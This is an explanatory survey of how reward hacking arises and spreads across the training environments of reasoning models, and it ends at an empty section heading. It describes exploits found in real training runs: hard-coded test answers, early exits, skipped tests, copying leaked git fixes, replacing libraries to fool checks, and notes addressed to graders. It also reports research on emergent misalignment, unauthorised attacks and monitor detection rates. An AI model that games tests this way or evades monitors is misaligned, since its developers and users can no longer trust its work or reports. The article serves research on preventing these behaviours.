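# How reward hacking spreads across the training environments of reasoning models

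## How reasoning models are trained on many graded tasks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended, for instance by switching off the software tests that would have revealed a fault. Developers now train one model on dozens or hundreds of kinds of task, and some of the scoring programs have flaws. It is an open question whether a trick that raises the score on a flawed task will also appear on tasks where it has never done so, and the answer depends on how the training works.

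Reward hacking predates language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. Because the agent learned only one game, the trick could not carry over to other tasks, as it could in a language model, which uses the same weights for every task.

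### From attempts to an update

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the basic procedure. The trainer draws a question *Q*, and the model generates several candidate solutions, *a*₁ to *a*_G. The question's verifier, *V*, gives each solution a reward, *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with a positive reward more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next question. The reward is a single number for the whole attempt, with no record of how the attempt passed.

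Large runs use thousands of attempts for each update to the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run in which the chip maker NVIDIA used 256 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each, for a total of 4,096 attempts per update. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA raised this batch size to 8,192 for a larger successor, again with 16 attempts per prompt.

The model makes several attempts at each prompt so that they can be compared. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the update can favour what the successful one did. If all of them pass or all of them fail, the update has nothing to favour, as Barber and Denain explain in an article for the research group Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks, several of whom wanted a task to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before they would train on it. In *Avalon-M1*,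 a report on training teams of cooperating agents, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) discard any group of 16 attempts with identical scores.

Training therefore cannot reinforce an exploit, meaning any way to obtain reward without doing the task as intended, until the model has produced it at least once. If a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, a group of attempts without an exploit will all fail and teach the model nothing. If one attempt uses an exploit, it becomes the group's only success, and the update reinforces only the exploit.

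### Environments and the training mix

Barber and Denain note that some builders use "environment" to mean one software container with one task, while others mean a collection with many tasks. For tracing exploits, the most useful definition is a complete task setting, which includes a prompt or family of similar prompts, the tools the model may use, and a grader. The grader is the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward. It may run unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns the right output), compare an answer with a reference, or be a second language model that scores the attempt against a list of criteria.

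Developers can swap environments in and out of training. In the library behind *INTELLECT-3* (2025), each environment is an installable Python module, separate from the training code, and the same modules are used for both training and evaluation. A flaw in a module's grader is therefore present wherever the module is used, including in the tests a developer runs after training.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, sets a minimum condition for a trainable task: the grader *R* must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference end state that the task's builder knows to be correct. A grader that meets this condition can still reward an exploit, which is a route to some other end state where *R* returns 1 although the instruction remains unfulfilled. The check can't reveal exploits because it tests only two of a very large number of possible states. *UI-Mate*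 therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests each grader against the instruction itself. An environment is exploitable if its grader rewards at least one exploit within the model's reach.

The training mix is the set of environments in one training run, together with the weight each receives. NVIDIA's mix for Nemotron 3 Super had 21 environments drawing on 37 datasets, covering mathematics, code, science questions, instruction following, safety, long documents, puzzles and tool use. Zarov and colleagues used 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks. Science and education accounted for 22 of those environments, or 15%, but 85% of the tasks. Zarov and colleagues drew an environment first and then a task within it. Drawing tasks at random from the whole pool would have devoted most of the run to science and education. The exploitable share of a mix must therefore be measured by weight,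 because a count of faulty environments or tasks can be far off.

The sampling weights can also change during training. The sampler in *Avalon-M1* favours environments where the average reward is changing fastest, on the reasoning that the model is learning most there. Under this rule, a newly found exploit that sharply raised an environment's scores would also draw more training to that environment until the scores levelled off.

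All of these environments update one set of weights. The trainer combines the weight changes computed from each attempt and reserves no part of the model for any particular environment. Developers train on the environments together because it gives better results. NVIDIA found that training on all environments at once brought stable gains, while training on a single one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put attempts from every task type into each update. When they instead alternated between batches that each contained a single type, tool use broke down and reward collapsed. NVIDIA's regressions are a first indication that training in one environment changes behaviour in others, though they are losses of ability and do not show an exploit spreading.

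Some developers instead train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists, either by merging their weights or by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the others' output. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples of this approach and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models trained on mixed domains. Zhang and colleagues list more recent DeepSeek and Kimi models among those that use specialists. A specialist's exploit could still reach the final model, but by imitation. NVIDIA, which otherwise used a single mix, trained Nemotron 3 Super on full software-engineering tasks in a separate, later stage because those attempts take much longer to generate.

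### One coding task, two ways to pass

Suppose a model is asked to write a function `is_prime` that reports whether a number is prime, a toy task that *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also uses as an illustration. The grader runs four tests, on 7, 8, 11 and 15, and the model makes 16 attempts. Ten contain mistakes and fail. Five pass using a correct method, checking for divisors up to the square root of the number. In the remaining attempt, the model opens the test file, reads the four expected values and writes a function that returns "true" for 7 and 11 and "false" for everything else. This function also passes because none of the tests use a number it gets wrong, such as 13.

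The grader gives six attempts a 1 and ten attempts a 0, and the update makes all six successful attempts more likely, including the hard-coded one. Zarov and colleagues describe popular training methods as applying the same credit to every token (word or word fragment) of an attempt. In the hard-coded attempt, the update therefore reinforces opening the test file and reasoning in writing about what the tests check, as well as the final lines of code. Opening the test file can also help on other tasks, unlike the table of four numbers, so it is at least plausible that training here could alter behaviour elsewhere.

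In the toy case the exploit scores no higher than honest work, but in a real case from *Avalon-M1* an exploit scored far higher. One environment asked the agents to write a compiler for the C programming language. By design, the agents' workspace contained the test programs and gcc, a standard C compiler that the tools needed for other steps. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. The environment's builders had foreseen lookup tables, so they graded on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. But the agent had indexed its table on a version of each program with names and spacing removed, so the table matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. When Zarov and colleagues rewrote the programs more deeply, for example by expressing constants differently, the table missed 98.6% of them.

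### Four places where an exploit can appear

When an exploit becomes more frequent during training, the important fact is which environments the increase occurs in. Four situations look alike in a list of incidents but have different implications.

| Where the model uses or tries the exploit | Has training rewarded it there? | Can it show transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment that first rewarded it | Yes | No |
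| Another training environment whose grader also rewards it | Yes | No |
| A training environment whose grader does not reward it | No | Yes |
| A held-out environment, which the developer uses only for testing | No | Yes |

Transfer is a rise in hacking, caused by training, in environments where hacking was never rewarded. An agent that keeps using its lookup table in the compiler environment, where the table earned reward, shows only the ordinary effect of reinforcement learning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this ordinary effect clearly in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They made it possible for a model to edit the unit tests that decided its reward but told it not to, and the share of cheating solutions rose steadily over the run.

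When many environments share a flaw, the hacking that results is easy to mistake for transfer. In a training run for a frontier model, Baker and colleagues found two exploits that came to affect nearly every training environment. One ended the program early, before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that made the testing software skip tests. Both exploits earned reward across those environments because of the same bugs, and the rate of each fell quickly once the team patched them. Some of the first tries in each environment, before any had been rewarded there, may have been transfer in the strict sense, but an overall rate doesn't separate them from the tries that followed a reward.

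In a training environment with a sound grader, an exploit earns nothing, and if another attempt in the same group passes honestly, training makes the exploit less likely. Hacking that spreads from other environments raises the rate of attempted exploits while this correction lowers it, so a low rate may mean only that the correction is working. When every attempt at a task fails, the scores are equal and provide no training signal, so attempted exploits on the hardest tasks can go uncorrected.

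Held-out environments remove the local pressure because the model is not updated after the test. *RLVE* (2025), a study of reasoning ability, uses training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and keeps 50 test environments outside all of them. Whole environments have to be held out because new tasks from a training environment come with the same grader, which may have the same flaw, so testing on them would measure the shared-flaw case again.

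### Measuring a rise

The basic measurement is the hack rate, the fraction of attempts in which the model uses an exploit or, on a broader count, tries to use one. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a passing attempt may have used an exploit, and someone has to read the attempt, or trust another model to read it, to find out. The rate is also hard to interpret, since a model that can solve more tasks has less reason to cheat.

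An impossible task avoids both difficulties because it cannot be passed honestly, so every pass is an exploit. Zhong and colleagues make such tasks from existing coding benchmarks by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. They either alter one expected value, so that a function whose correct answer is 2 must return 3, or add a second test that requires a different output for the same input. They instruct the model to follow the specification when it conflicts with the tests. They check that the tasks drawn from real software repositories are impossible by running the known correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and they discard any task that either solution passes. This removed 8.8% of these tasks with an altered value and 3.4% of those with an added test.

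On impossible tasks, the pass rate counts only successful exploits, so a model that searches for hidden tests and fails to find them scores zero. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On one set of these tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Two hack rates are comparable only if the prompt, the tools and the number of tries are the same. Impossible tasks also do harm if they enter training unnoticed, because they reward only exploits. For a related reason, some builders interviewed by Barber and Denain distrust tasks with a pass rate of zero and want a person to solve such a task unaided first.

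Even an accurately measured hack rate on a held-out environment does not establish transfer, because the model may have behaved that way before training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that one model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7% after training that rewarded only the gaming of code tests. Only the increase of 22.5 percentage points, well under half of the final rate, needs explaining.

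Studies of released models usually lack that earlier number. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, placed frontier models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every one still tried to recover it, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui argues that the models acquired this habit in leaky training environments. That may well be right, but programmers search project histories too, so a model could have learned the practice from human-written text. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer by comparing two related models on the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. The two share a base model, but V3 went through its own post-training, so it is not simply an earlier version of R1-Zero.

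The cleaner design tests one model before and after a known course of training, using the same held-out tasks and prompts. Even then, a rise in the hack rate might come from the training as a whole rather than the exploits in it. For example, long practice on sound coding tasks could make a model more persistent or better at finding files. To rule this out, an experimenter can train a second copy of the starting model for just as long on the same tasks with the graders repaired. The difference between the two copies' hack rates on held-out environments is then the best estimate of what the rewarded exploits added.

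## Three views of how far learned exploits spread

Researchers disagree about how large that difference is and how far it reaches beyond the faulty environments, partly because one rewarded behaviour can teach several different lessons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both lessons produce the same behaviour on the training levels, and they produce different behaviour only on a level where the coin lies somewhere else.

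It is also unclear what a model learns from a rewarded exploit. The reward for the hard-coded `is_prime` attempt might teach the model to work out what a grader will accept, or only to open test files where they exist. The model may also have already been inclined to do all of this, in which case the reward added little. Each view has defenders, and each implies different behavior in environments outside training.

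### A general habit of satisfying graders

The broadest view is that rewarded exploits teach a model to aim for whatever the grader will accept, and that it then does this wherever it can see or guess at a grader. In the first experiment on the question, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, on its own highest-scoring answers to four sets of flawed tasks. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often as before on four other sets.

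The same study offers an explanation. When a flawed task rewards an exploit, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The exploits differ from task to task, but some of the reasoning is common to all of them, so training reinforces that reasoning most, and the model then applies it to new tasks. For example, if ten environments have unrelated bugs, each exploit earns reward in only one environment, but the thought "how will this be checked?" can precede all ten exploits.

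This matters most for elaborate exploits, which a model is unlikely to find by accident or copy from human writing. A model that already works out how to satisfy each new grader will search for them. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* treats transfer as important because it affects whether models will ever discover the sophisticated exploits that would do real damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly claims that the model stops depending on one loophole and follows whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimise.

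Some support comes from models trained to imitate reward hacking. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on demonstrations of harmless hacking in many kinds of task, and the models went on to hack in new ways. A large fraction of the demonstrations had nothing to do with computers, so familiarity with test files can't be the whole explanation. However, these models were copying examples, and a model that discovers exploits through reinforcement learning may learn something else.

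In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that their models misbehaved in unrelated situations after learning to hack in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. For example, the models sabotaged work or cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment". In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They reproduced the hacking consistently but the wider misconduct only some of the time.

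A model that has learned a habit of satisfying graders should behave normally when no grader is in sight, but one whose character has changed more generally may misbehave anyway. The newest evidence from Anthropic fits the habit explanation better. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model pursued reward by harmful means where there was a clear grader and appeared aligned elsewhere.

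The habit view therefore predicts that hacking will rise in any held-out environment where the model can identify the grader, even if that environment shares no tools, subject matter or bugs with the training mix.

### A set of techniques for similar tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, drew a more modest conclusion from a similar run. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. They judged that the models acquired "a toolkit of specific, transferable reward-hacking strategies" and a slight preference for using them over honest work. These strategies include reading the test file to return the expected output, and ending the program early with the exit code that signals success. Both transfer in the strict sense, because they can work in environments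 the model has never seen, but they work only where there is a test file to read or an exit code to fake.

Yudelson and Ivanov's main argument is that the spread was uneven. Hacking increased a lot on some held-out tests and little on others, whereas a general drive for reward should increase it by similar amounts wherever reward can be gamed. The trained models also often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

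Yudelson and Ivanov had designed their environments to encourage a broader lesson. A model can memorise some exploits, such as raising the signal that makes testing software skip its tests, and use them on every task without looking at the task. Other exploits require it to study each grader. Yudelson and Ivanov expected these to spread more, since the model has to reason about the grader each time. Yet most earlier reports of broad misconduct came from training on memorisable exploits. One explanation they consider is that a model may develop a single identity as a hacker if it repeats a few tricks endlessly, but only separate skills if the tricks vary. They concede that this explanation is somewhat after the fact. If it is right, training on ten different bugs would make hacking spread less than training on one bug ten times, the opposite of what the argument from common reasoning implies.

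Yudelson and Ivanov list several other possible causes of the unevenness. Nearly all their environments were software engineering, so the techniques may have suited only software tasks. The run may have been too short or poorly tuned. Or the models may not have been capable enough to learn a general strategy, even though one would have earned them a good deal of reward. If capability was the limit, stronger models will move beyond the toolkit and learn a general strategy.

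The 2026 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* presents a stricter version of the view, separating "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Removing the reason for the behaviour distinguishes the two. Suppose a model habitually overstates how well its work went, and a user says that this annoys them and they would rather hear about failures. A model pursuing approval would change its reports, while a model with a reflex would carry on as before. The essay reports that Anthropic's Opus models readily acknowledge such a preference but almost never act on it.

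That evidence is personal experience, and one of Højmark's co-authors replied sharply that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing the team's experiments as more rigorous evidence. The essay's author accepted those findings and limited the claim to the part of ordinary use where the reflexes show up. Another commenter suggested that ordinary use may be misleading because realistic requests resemble training tasks with complicated grading criteria, where the reward is hard to guess and the easiest way to earn it is to do what the user plausibly wants. A habit of satisfying graders could then look like ordinary helpfulness until the model meets a crude grader whose criteria it can guess.

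The toolkit view predicts that hacking rises most in held-out environments that use the same tools and kinds of test as the training mix, less as these differ, and hardly at all where none of the learned techniques applies. It is therefore easiest to test in an environment where the grader is plainly visible but nothing else is familiar.

### Causes other than faulty graders

In both the habit view and the toolkit view, reward hacking starts to spread with a rewarded exploit. According to a third group of explanations, faulty environments matter less, because ordinary training already pushes models towards reasoning about reward or because models had learned about reward hacking before reinforcement learning began.

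The case for ordinary training rests on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study of OpenAI's models by Schoen (of the evaluation group Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (of OpenAI). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model, such as guessing about hidden tests that the task never mentions. They examined a period in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capability and came before any safety training. Metagaming became more common during that period, although the rate of observed successful hacking in the training environments stayed very low.

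They describe metagaming as "convergently useful reasoning", which is plausible because it can help a model solve tasks honestly. On a difficult programming task with hidden tests and a sound grader, a model that reasons about which unusual inputs the tests are likely to include will handle those inputs and pass without cheating. The same reasoning could also be the first step of a cheat, but the grader checks only whether the code works, so it rewards the attempt. Sound environments can therefore reinforce the reasoning that the habit view attributes to faulty ones, and would do so far more often than faulty ones in a training mix with few faults.

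Reasoning about a grader is not the same as cheating it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that metagaming is not harmful in itself. A companion experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, shows behavior closer to cheating. It gives the model a minimal task in which a hint about reward conflicts with the direct instruction. The model followed the hint more often as capability-focused training progressed.

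Defenders of the habit view can reply that a very low rate of hacking is still above zero, and that the observed rate omits any exploit OpenAI's monitoring missed. A few rewarded exploits might have been enough to teach the habit. The o3 study can't rule this out because it didn't include a second copy of the model trained with every fault repaired.

Another explanation is prior knowledge. Language models are trained on papers and forum discussions about reward hacking long before they are given a graded task. In an experiment described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic further trained models on invented documents that discussed hacking without demonstrating it. Some described a fictional setting in which models hack, and others a setting in which they do not. The first kind raised hack rates and the second lowered them, and the change often survived later training.

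Knowledge of this kind might also determine what other misconduct accompanies the hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues, and later Golechha and colleagues, used such documents to teach their models about particular exploits before reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov did not, and they saw essentially no misconduct beyond hacking. They suggest that the documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. However, both earlier teams also found some misconduct when they described the exploits in the prompt instead, though a prompt may have a similar effect.

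A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post extended the idea, arguing that coding agents that hack but otherwise behave decently now exist, and that text about them has entered the training data for new models. A new model that learns to hack may therefore come to behave like those agents rather than like a villain. The commenter thought this plausible for Kimi K2.5 but unlikely for GPT-OSS. Another commenter reported that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks had failed and gone unpublished. Outsiders can't check that report, but if it is accurate, the published successes make emergent misalignment look more common than it is.

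Models may also be able to use exploits before training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look for them. Two models, however, showed some ability to replace real functionality with a mock-up only after the fine-tuning. The result is also consistent with the toolkit view, provided that the model already knew the exploits and training made it more likely to use them.

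These explanations predict that reward-seeking will rise even in a training run whose graders are all sound, and that fixing flawed graders will make little difference to hacking on held-out tasks. If the cause is prior knowledge, hack rates should also change when developers alter the text a model reads without changing the environments.

### Four questions that divide the views

The views disagree on four points that experiments or disclosures could settle, at least in part.

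| Question | General habit | Set of techniques | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do training faults explain what released models do? | Yes, including exploits of new kinds | Yes, where the exploit resembles a rewarded one | Only in part |
| Does hacking reach unlike environments? | Yes, wherever a grader is visible | Hardly | Yes, but faulty graders are not the reason |
| How much exposure does it take? | Possibly little | Enough to learn each technique | None |
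| Does clean training hold it back? | Sound graders alone do not | Yes, on tasks like the clean ones | Sound graders alone do not |

Outsiders rarely know what was in a released model's training mix, so it is hard to trace the model's behaviour back to its training. Qi and colleagues instead tested their own model before and after training it on exploitable environments. In simulations of recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, the model made unauthorised attacks only after that training. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not whether it did so in models that other companies trained on other mixes.

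The answer to the second question depends largely on which environments count as unlike. Two environments can differ in their tools, subject, kind of grader or the exploit they allow, and a model might carry an exploit across one of these differences but not another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that reward hacking spreads from sycophancy to gaming code tests and vice versa, though the two tasks have very little in common.

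Neither Qi and colleagues nor Yudelson and Ivanov can say much about how small amounts of exposure affect spread, because both teams chose environments that were exploitable. Qi and colleagues consider their run a plausible stand-in for what would happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent hacking. But a developer that has repaired most of its graders needs to know whether halving the remaining exploitable share would halve the spread or barely affect it.

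Clean training can mean training with sound graders or separate training in good conduct. Sound graders don't directly discourage a habit of satisfying graders, because honest work is what satisfies them. Training in good conduct does target the habit, but it has limits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models first trained in a set of rules or values still learned to hack on a subset of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The released version of o3 followed the toy environment's reward hints less often than the version from before safety training, but researchers who discussed the result disagreed about how much of the tendency was gone and how much was only hidden. A model that hacks less because it recognises a test will get the same score on it as a model that has lost the tendency.

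## Faulty environments that developers found in their own training mixes

Few developers publish the environments they train on, so most of what outsiders know about faults in real training mixes comes from the developers' own reports. These often describe in detail what went wrong, but are less helpful for judging how much of a mix was faulty, because some developers count environments, others count attempts, and all can count only the faults they noticed.

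### Exploits that worked almost everywhere and exploits that worked once

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues described the exploits they found while training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. During the run, GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the agent's attempts at coding tasks and flagged any that seemed to pass the tests without working code.

The two exploits that came to affect nearly every environment were ending the program early and making the testing software skip its tests. Neither required any understanding of the task, and both worked wherever the testing code had the same bugs. They were easy to find because they were so common. The researchers noticed the early exit at about the same time as GPT-4o flagged it. GPT-4o flagged the skipped tests first, but the researchers thought they would have noticed them soon after. Once they knew what to look for, they could find both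 exploits with a simple text search.

Other exploits worked only on particular problems. When the tests covered little of the code, the agent wrote empty stand-ins for the functions it was supposed to build. Some environments still contained compiled files from the reference solution, which the agent decompiled to recover the answer. OpenAI normally stopped agents from editing the tests, but on some problems the tests relied on outside libraries, so the agent changed those instead. It wrote its own version of pandas, a large data-analysis library, to replace the functions that checked its results.

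A bug in shared testing code makes almost the whole mix exploitable, although a single patch can fix every environment. Faults in individual problems affect less of the mix, but developers have to find them one at a time. Baker and colleagues don't say how many environments have such faults, which appear in their data only as small spikes in GPT-4o's alarms.

The list of exploits alone doesn't show whether the model learned a general habit of satisfying graders or a set of techniques. Decompiling a file and rewriting a library have little in common except their purpose, which might suggest a general habit. But each exploit could also earn reward on the problem where it worked, so the model may have discovered each one separately.

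The list also depends on what GPT-4o could detect. It caught 95% of the uses of the two widespread exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the agent's actions and output. Both exploits were simple enough to find with a text search, and GPT-4o may catch a smaller share of subtler ones. Baker and colleagues add that patching only the exploits a monitor catches may push the model towards those the monitor misses, though they had seen no evidence of this.

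### Answers left in the environment

Many coding environments start from a real bug in a public software project. The builder takes the version from just before the project's programmers fixed the bug, asks the agent to fix it, and grades the result with hidden tests. Most such projects store their past versions in Git. As Gui explains, builders usually copy the project with its full history and then reset it to the earlier version. If they do this carelessly, the copy still contains the later history, including the official fix, which an agent can display with a single command.

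Zhang and colleagues found this fault and several like it in the environments they used to train 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One environment, CodeWorld, asks the agent to add features to existing software. In one attempt, the agent found a finished copy of the missing code in a folder left over from building the software and copied it into place. Agents also recovered answers from installed packages and download caches.

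In one early run, 12.33% of all attempts in CodeWorld used a leaked answer in this way, as did 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training therefore reinforced these copied answers. The two figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward. CodeWorld's tasks were hard. When the team screened 3,122 of them by having a model attempt each one eight times, it failed all eight attempts on 2,566. On tasks like these, a copied answer may be the only success in its group of attempts.

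A hack rate can be much lower than the exploitable share. In a later stage of training, Zhang and colleagues took a quarter of the attempts in each update from CodeWorld. If the early run used the same split, about 3% of all its attempts copied an answer in CodeWorld. But if most CodeWorld tasks contained a leak, the exploitable share was closer to a quarter.

The team removed the later Git history, the leftover build files and the spare copies of the code. They also isolated the test files and restored them before grading, so that an agent could not change the tests used to grade it.

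Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in two benchmarks they used only for testing, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs, and FeatureBench, which consists of tasks to add new features. On one bug in the web framework Django, the model displayed the official fix with `git show` and then edited the function. The model may have carried this habit over from training, but a model with no training on leaky environments might also have found the answers, because the benchmarks contained the same kinds of leak. The benchmarks also closely resembled the training tasks, since the team had built CodeWorld by adapting FeatureBench's construction method. Evidence of transfer would require the original Qwen model's hack rate on the same benchmarks, and preferably also the rate of a copy trained after the repairs.

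Several other teams found leaked Git history in their environments. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that agents read this history at rates of 4.6–20.5% before the developers added defences, and edited test files at rates of 2.4–19.4%. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), an audit of pilot runs found agents searching the history for later versions, downloading updates from the original project and looking for the fix on public code-hosting sites. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's developers saw a tendency to hack in early experiments. They deleted the later history from every task, then used a separate agent to look for remaining leaks. The agent found many routes to reward that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up did not cover.

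Some of these leaks come from task collections that many developers can use. Zarov and colleagues traced theirs to particular collections, each with its own version of the fault. SWE-smith, for example, inserts a bug into working code, but it had left that change uncommitted, so one Git command displayed the bug and another undid it. In MiMo, a collection of 2,698 coding tasks, 519 tasks still had the finished code on the project's main branch. A developer who trained on either collection without checking it would have had the same leaks.

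Removing the history does not help much if the agent can go online. After removing it from one collection, Zarov and colleagues audited 66 sessions and found that in 24 of them the agent had downloaded the project or the official fix from GitHub.

Their most widespread fault was that the feedback to the model contained some form of the reference answer, which happened in 60 environments. The team has since limited this feedback to correctness, scores and counts. If all 60 were among the 147 environments in their training mix, the fault affected 41% of the mix by count. That is probably the closest any developer has come to publishing the share of its environments that a model could exploit. The true share could be much smaller, because a leaked answer is exploitable only if the model can still use it to earn reward, for instance by submitting again. The share of training affected also depends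 on how heavily the 60 environments were sampled, which could make it higher or lower.

### Graders that rewarded the wrong behaviour

Graders that rely on a language model's judgement can fail even when no answer has leaked. Zhang and colleagues used one in Claw-Anything, an environment of office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. The grader was too lenient about tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. At step 93 of training, one attempt received full reward although the software had rejected its badly formatted calls 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 Claw-Anything attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the environment's reward soon collapsed.

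The team needed three repairs to fix the problem. They first returned to the model from step 70 and deducted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call, but performance was falling again by step 146. They then went back to step 130 and shortened the attempts, but the reward collapsed again at step 187. Finally, they went back to step 170 and made the first malformed call end the attempt with no reward, after which training stayed stable until step 270. The malformed calls don't appear to have gained the model anything. The grader had just failed to discourage them, so the environment was faulty but not exploitable in the usual sense.

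Anthropic did a similar rollback in response to behaviour more clearly aimed at a grader. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during reinforcement learning, the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their prompts, but the model wrote these notes even on tasks that didn't. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to its answers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned the behaviour, and changed the environments. Changing the environments alone would have removed the reward without directly undoing the earlier updates.

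Anthropic calls the notes an undesirable generalisation from the environments that did mention a reviewer. This is the closest to transfer of any behaviour that developers have reported from their own production runs. The account does not settle whether it is transfer, because it gives no rates and does not establish whether the notes went unrewarded on the tasks without a reviewer. If a language model graded some of those tasks and could see the notes, the notes may have raised the score there too, in which case ordinary reinforcement would explain them.

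The notes could also have more than one explanation. The model may suspect that every task has a hidden grader and address it just in case. Or it may have picked up a habit from the environments with a reviewer, in which case it would write the same notes whether or not they could help. Removing the incentive would show which explanation is right, for example by telling the model that only automatic tests will decide its score.

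### The month-long freeze at Anthropic

Anthropic discovered only late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the model tended to reward hack, and it has been building tools to monitor its training since then. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was still producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them or filter them out.

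In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One team rebuilt the underlying code, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before the company would train on it again. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

This figure includes broken tasks and misconfigured environments as well as exploitable ones. *LEGO-RL* describes faults that waste computing time but don't necessarily reward an exploit. In 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the reference solution itself, so the result no longer depended on the agent's work. If every attempt passes for that reason, the task teaches the model nothing. The same is true when every attempt fails because the grader needs an internet connection and doesn't have one.

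Impossible tasks are more harmful, because they reward only exploits. Anthropic says that these tasks, and environments that are merely vulnerable to cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The 10% could therefore be mostly harmless failures or mostly environments that reward exploits.

It also covers only the faults that the review caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in the month of the freeze, acknowledges that the company's checks before training had missed some problematic environments and that their effectiveness had not been measured. The company had tested a main component of its monitoring during training on a set of realistic exploits, and that component detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue.

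The review missed exploits that left no edited test file or suspicious command behind. In some, the model completed only the part of the task that the grader would check. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. Such exploits may therefore be more common in environments that pass the review than the few reported cases suggest. Some of Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed correct alarms as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

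The company knew of at least 80 exploitable environments, since it later trained a model on that many for *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Either a model had hacked each environment in a real training run, or a quality review had found that a model could. Without the total number of environments, we can't calculate what share these 80 represent.

### Reasoning text that graders could read

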